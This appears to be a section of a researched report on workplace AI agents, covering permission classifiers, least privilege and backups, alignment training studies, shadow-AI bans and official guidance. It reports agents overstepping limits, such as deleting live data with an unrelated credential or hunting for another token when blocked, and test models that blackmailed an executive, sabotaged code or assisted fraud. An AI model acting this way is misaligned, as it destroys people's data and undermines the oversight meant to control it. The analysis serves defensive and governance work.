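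Anthropic has made automatic review the default on several subscription plans. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic sells the agent and designed the comparison, so the 89% needs independent confirmation, and it may not apply to byproducts. Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier may allow a risky action if the user's intention is ambiguous or the classifier has too little information about the surrounding systems. Byproducts arise in these conditions. Yan also cites a stress test by Ji and colleagues in which automated permission systems missed some oversteps when the requests were deliberately ambiguous.

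### Limits on what a deletion can destroy

The argument for least privilege, backups and undo comes from individual cases. A deletion like the one at PocketOS takes several steps, and a different safeguard can interrupt each one.

| Step | What would interrupt it | When that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds a credential unrelated to its task. | Keeping credentials out of files the agent can read | The agent's own credential is powerful enough. |
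| It uses the credential to order a deletion. | Least privilege, such as a token that works only in the test environment | The task itself requires the right to delete. |
| The service carries out the order. | A waiting period during which the owner can undo it | Nobody notices before the period ends. |
| The live data disappear. | A backup that the same credential cannot delete | The backup is out of date, or nobody can restore it. |

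A backup has to be separate because otherwise one mistake can defeat two safeguards. Suppose a narrow token fails to stop one wrong deletion in ten, and the backup is unusable one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the company loses data in one wrong deletion out of 100. If any credential that can delete the data can also delete the backup, the company loses data in one out of ten, as if it had no backup.

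None of these measures covers every byproduct. The agent that turned on password login for a whole machine needed administrator rights for the account it was setting up, so limiting its access to what the task required would still have let it make that change. Undo can restore deleted files, but it can't retrieve a confidential file that has already reached a stranger.

Narrowing an agent's access can also create obstacles that lead to shortcuts. For example, an agent whose token doesn't work may look for another. In the small follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, giving agents an approved way to report the obstacle made shortcuts much rarer, so a company that restricts access has reason to provide one too.

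Least privilege also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to know in advance what a task requires. Yan describes several research systems that try to automate this. Progent generates rules about which tools an agent may use and with what inputs, and MiniScope works out narrow permissions from the access settings that online services already offer. A sandbox isolates the agent's tools from everything else, so nobody has to decide on each permission separately, but Anthropic describes it as high-maintenance because every new capability needs configuring. Sandboxes can also leak, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026.

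### Training

Developers can also try to train agents to behave better, which would help even where nobody has set up permissions or backups. But training covers a limited set of situations, and byproducts arise in situations nobody anticipated.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such training carries over, using the fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had blackmailed an executive. Training a model to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on one such test to about zero, although giving advice looks quite unlike acting as an agent. Training on cases that resembled the test also improved the test score, but not results on separate audits.

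Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that the blackmail rate fell from 22% to 3% when the training answers included ethical deliberation, but only to 15% when the same answers left it out. The advice data contained 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) and worked as well as 85 million tokens of imitation test cases.

The effect of such training can also depend on what a model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different specifications, which set out how a model should behave, and then gave the models identical further training. The models could end up with different values depending on which specification the documents discussed.

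Models now do better on the old dilemmas, but they still fail in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in new scenarios. These tests, like the blackmail one, involve a moral conflict that the model can recognise. Byproducts often involve no such conflict, because the agent failed to see that a setting or a file mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 took none of the forbidden shortcuts it was offered, yet it did harm in most of the severe cases that Jones and colleagues built from harmless requests. Training has thus improved results on some tests, but mostly on a different problem from the one an office faces when it asks an agent to tidy a folder.

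### Do bans only drive use out of sight?

The safeguards so far depend on the company knowing about the agent. To deal with shadow agents, a company can ban them, offer approved alternatives, keep a register or notify users. People who write about shadow AI often claim that a ban only hides the problem. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking pushes people towards personal devices, where the company sees even less, and they cite a modelling study as evidence that prohibition alone does not work.

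That study is Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, which concerns employees' personal accounts on services such as ChatGPT. It scores companies at five levels, from "prohibition" to "optimized". One of its measures is the share of protection that official risk frameworks offer on paper but that a company cannot enforce on personal accounts:

$$G = G_0\,(1-0.9\,T)$$

*G*<sub>0</sub> is the gap without technical controls, about 0.77. *T* is the share of seven types of technical control that the company uses, such as web filters and software that stops sensitive data from leaving. Bello and Hastings define "prohibition" as a written policy with no technical controls, so *T* is 0 and *G* stays at about 0.77. The finding that a ban leaves risk near the baseline is therefore an assumption of the model, not an observation of any company.

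A ban that a company enforced would score better under the same formula. With web filters and data-loss software, *T* would be 2/7 and the gap would fall to about 0.57. Adding software that tracks where sensitive data are stored would lower it to 0.47, the same score as the study's third level, which has these three controls plus approved tools and training. The scores are equal because Bello and Hastings assign no numbers to approved tools or training. They consider such measures essential but explain that any number would be false precision. The model therefore cannot show that alternatives work better than bans. They also describe it as showing directions, not measured effects.

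Their real cases do not settle the matter either. Samsung imposed its ban after a leak through a chatbot it had allowed, so the leak is not evidence of how well a ban works. In 2026, an employee of a community bank used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank then blocked such applications and tightened access to data. The case confirms that employees can use personal devices to get around a company's controls, but not that a ban leads them to do so.

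The claim also combines two questions, whether a ban hides use and whether it reduces use. Suppose 100 employees use unapproved agents, and after a ban 60 stop while 40 move to their own laptops. The company's scans then miss the remaining 40, but the number of users has still fallen by 60%. A ban merely hides use only if nearly everyone moves to devices the company doesn't scan.

Agents may be harder than chatbots to move to a personal laptop, because an agent there cannot reach the company's database unless the employee copies the data or a credential across. A ban might therefore reduce accidental deletions on company systems but make leaks more likely, since the copied files would be outside the company's monitoring.

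Evidence for approved alternatives is also thin. TechRadar reports that unauthorised use fell by 89% at a healthcare system that replaced its ban with approved tools, but some of that fall could be relabelling. If 89 of 100 unauthorised users were already using only a chatbot that the organisation then approved, unauthorised use would drop by 89% without anyone changing their behaviour. Approval could still be worthwhile, because it can bring a contract, access controls and a record of who uses the tool. It is plausible that better alternatives reduce shadow use, since many workers in surveys blame it on slow approval or inadequate approved tools. But some employees who have an approved tool use public ones anyway, so an alternative is unlikely to end shadow use.

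### Official advice

*Shadow IT*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in July 2023, does not mention AI agents, but its advice easily applies to them. The NCSC attributes most shadow IT to staff who are struggling to do their jobs with the tools they have. It recommends a quick, simple request process, fast access to unusual services under controls that organisations can tighten later, and no needless lockdowns. It also tells organisations not to blame or punish staff, because colleagues would then keep quiet about their own workarounds.

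The NCSC extended this advice to AI in a blog post on 7 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that the post aims to reduce shadow AI, not eliminate it. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, said organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know* presents the post as a call for a "crackdown", but the passages it quotes are about understanding what employees need. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* adds that simply banning AI tools is unlikely to be effective. The Australian government's *Manage unapproved AI use* similarly recommends making it safe for people to disclose what they use and telling them which tools are acceptable.

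Advice on approved agents is stricter. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), in guidance written with the NCSC and other international partners, recommends introducing agents gradually and limiting them to low-risk tasks, with strict privilege controls, monitoring and human oversight. After several incidents, the NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026 that also calls for sandboxing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance has yet to be published. These agencies' judgement carries some weight because they see many incidents and have no product to sell, but their recommendations do not show how much harm each measure prevents. For example, the tests of approval prompts show that human oversight can achieve little when it consists of clicking through commands.

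### Registers and notices

A register lists each agent with its permissions and a named owner. Its value is inferred from what happens without one. In the invented example of the sales analyst, the company could have used a register to find out whom to ask about the Monday report, and her move to another department would have been a reason to cancel the key. A register can include only the agents that staff declare or the company detects. Punishing people for undeclared agents would discourage them from coming forward and make the register less complete.

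An organisation can keep a shadow agent after finding it. Canale and Soulis cite a study that followed 27 shadow systems after their discovery. Organisations phased some out, replaced others, and kept some running under the IT department or the business unit that used them. A register makes keeping a system manageable, because somebody remains responsible for it.

Canale and Soulis prefer to notify users. When their detector finds an agent, it shows the employee a message with the company's policy and approved tools, which the employee must acknowledge. They expect this to work because most people use such agents in good faith and may not know that a policy exists. But in Okta's survey, which covered AI tools in general, nearly all the workers who had used an unapproved tool knew the rule. A message might still influence workers who know the rule by showing them that the company has detected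 the agent, or by pointing them to an alternative.

Employees could also tire of the notice, as they do of approval prompts. In the version Canale and Soulis tested, it reappears at every hourly scan for as long as the agent remains, even if the company has approved the tool. They recognise this risk and suggest showing the notice less often to people who have already acknowledged it. Their tests covered detection on a single laptop and did not measure whether employees who click "acknowledge" then stop using the agent.
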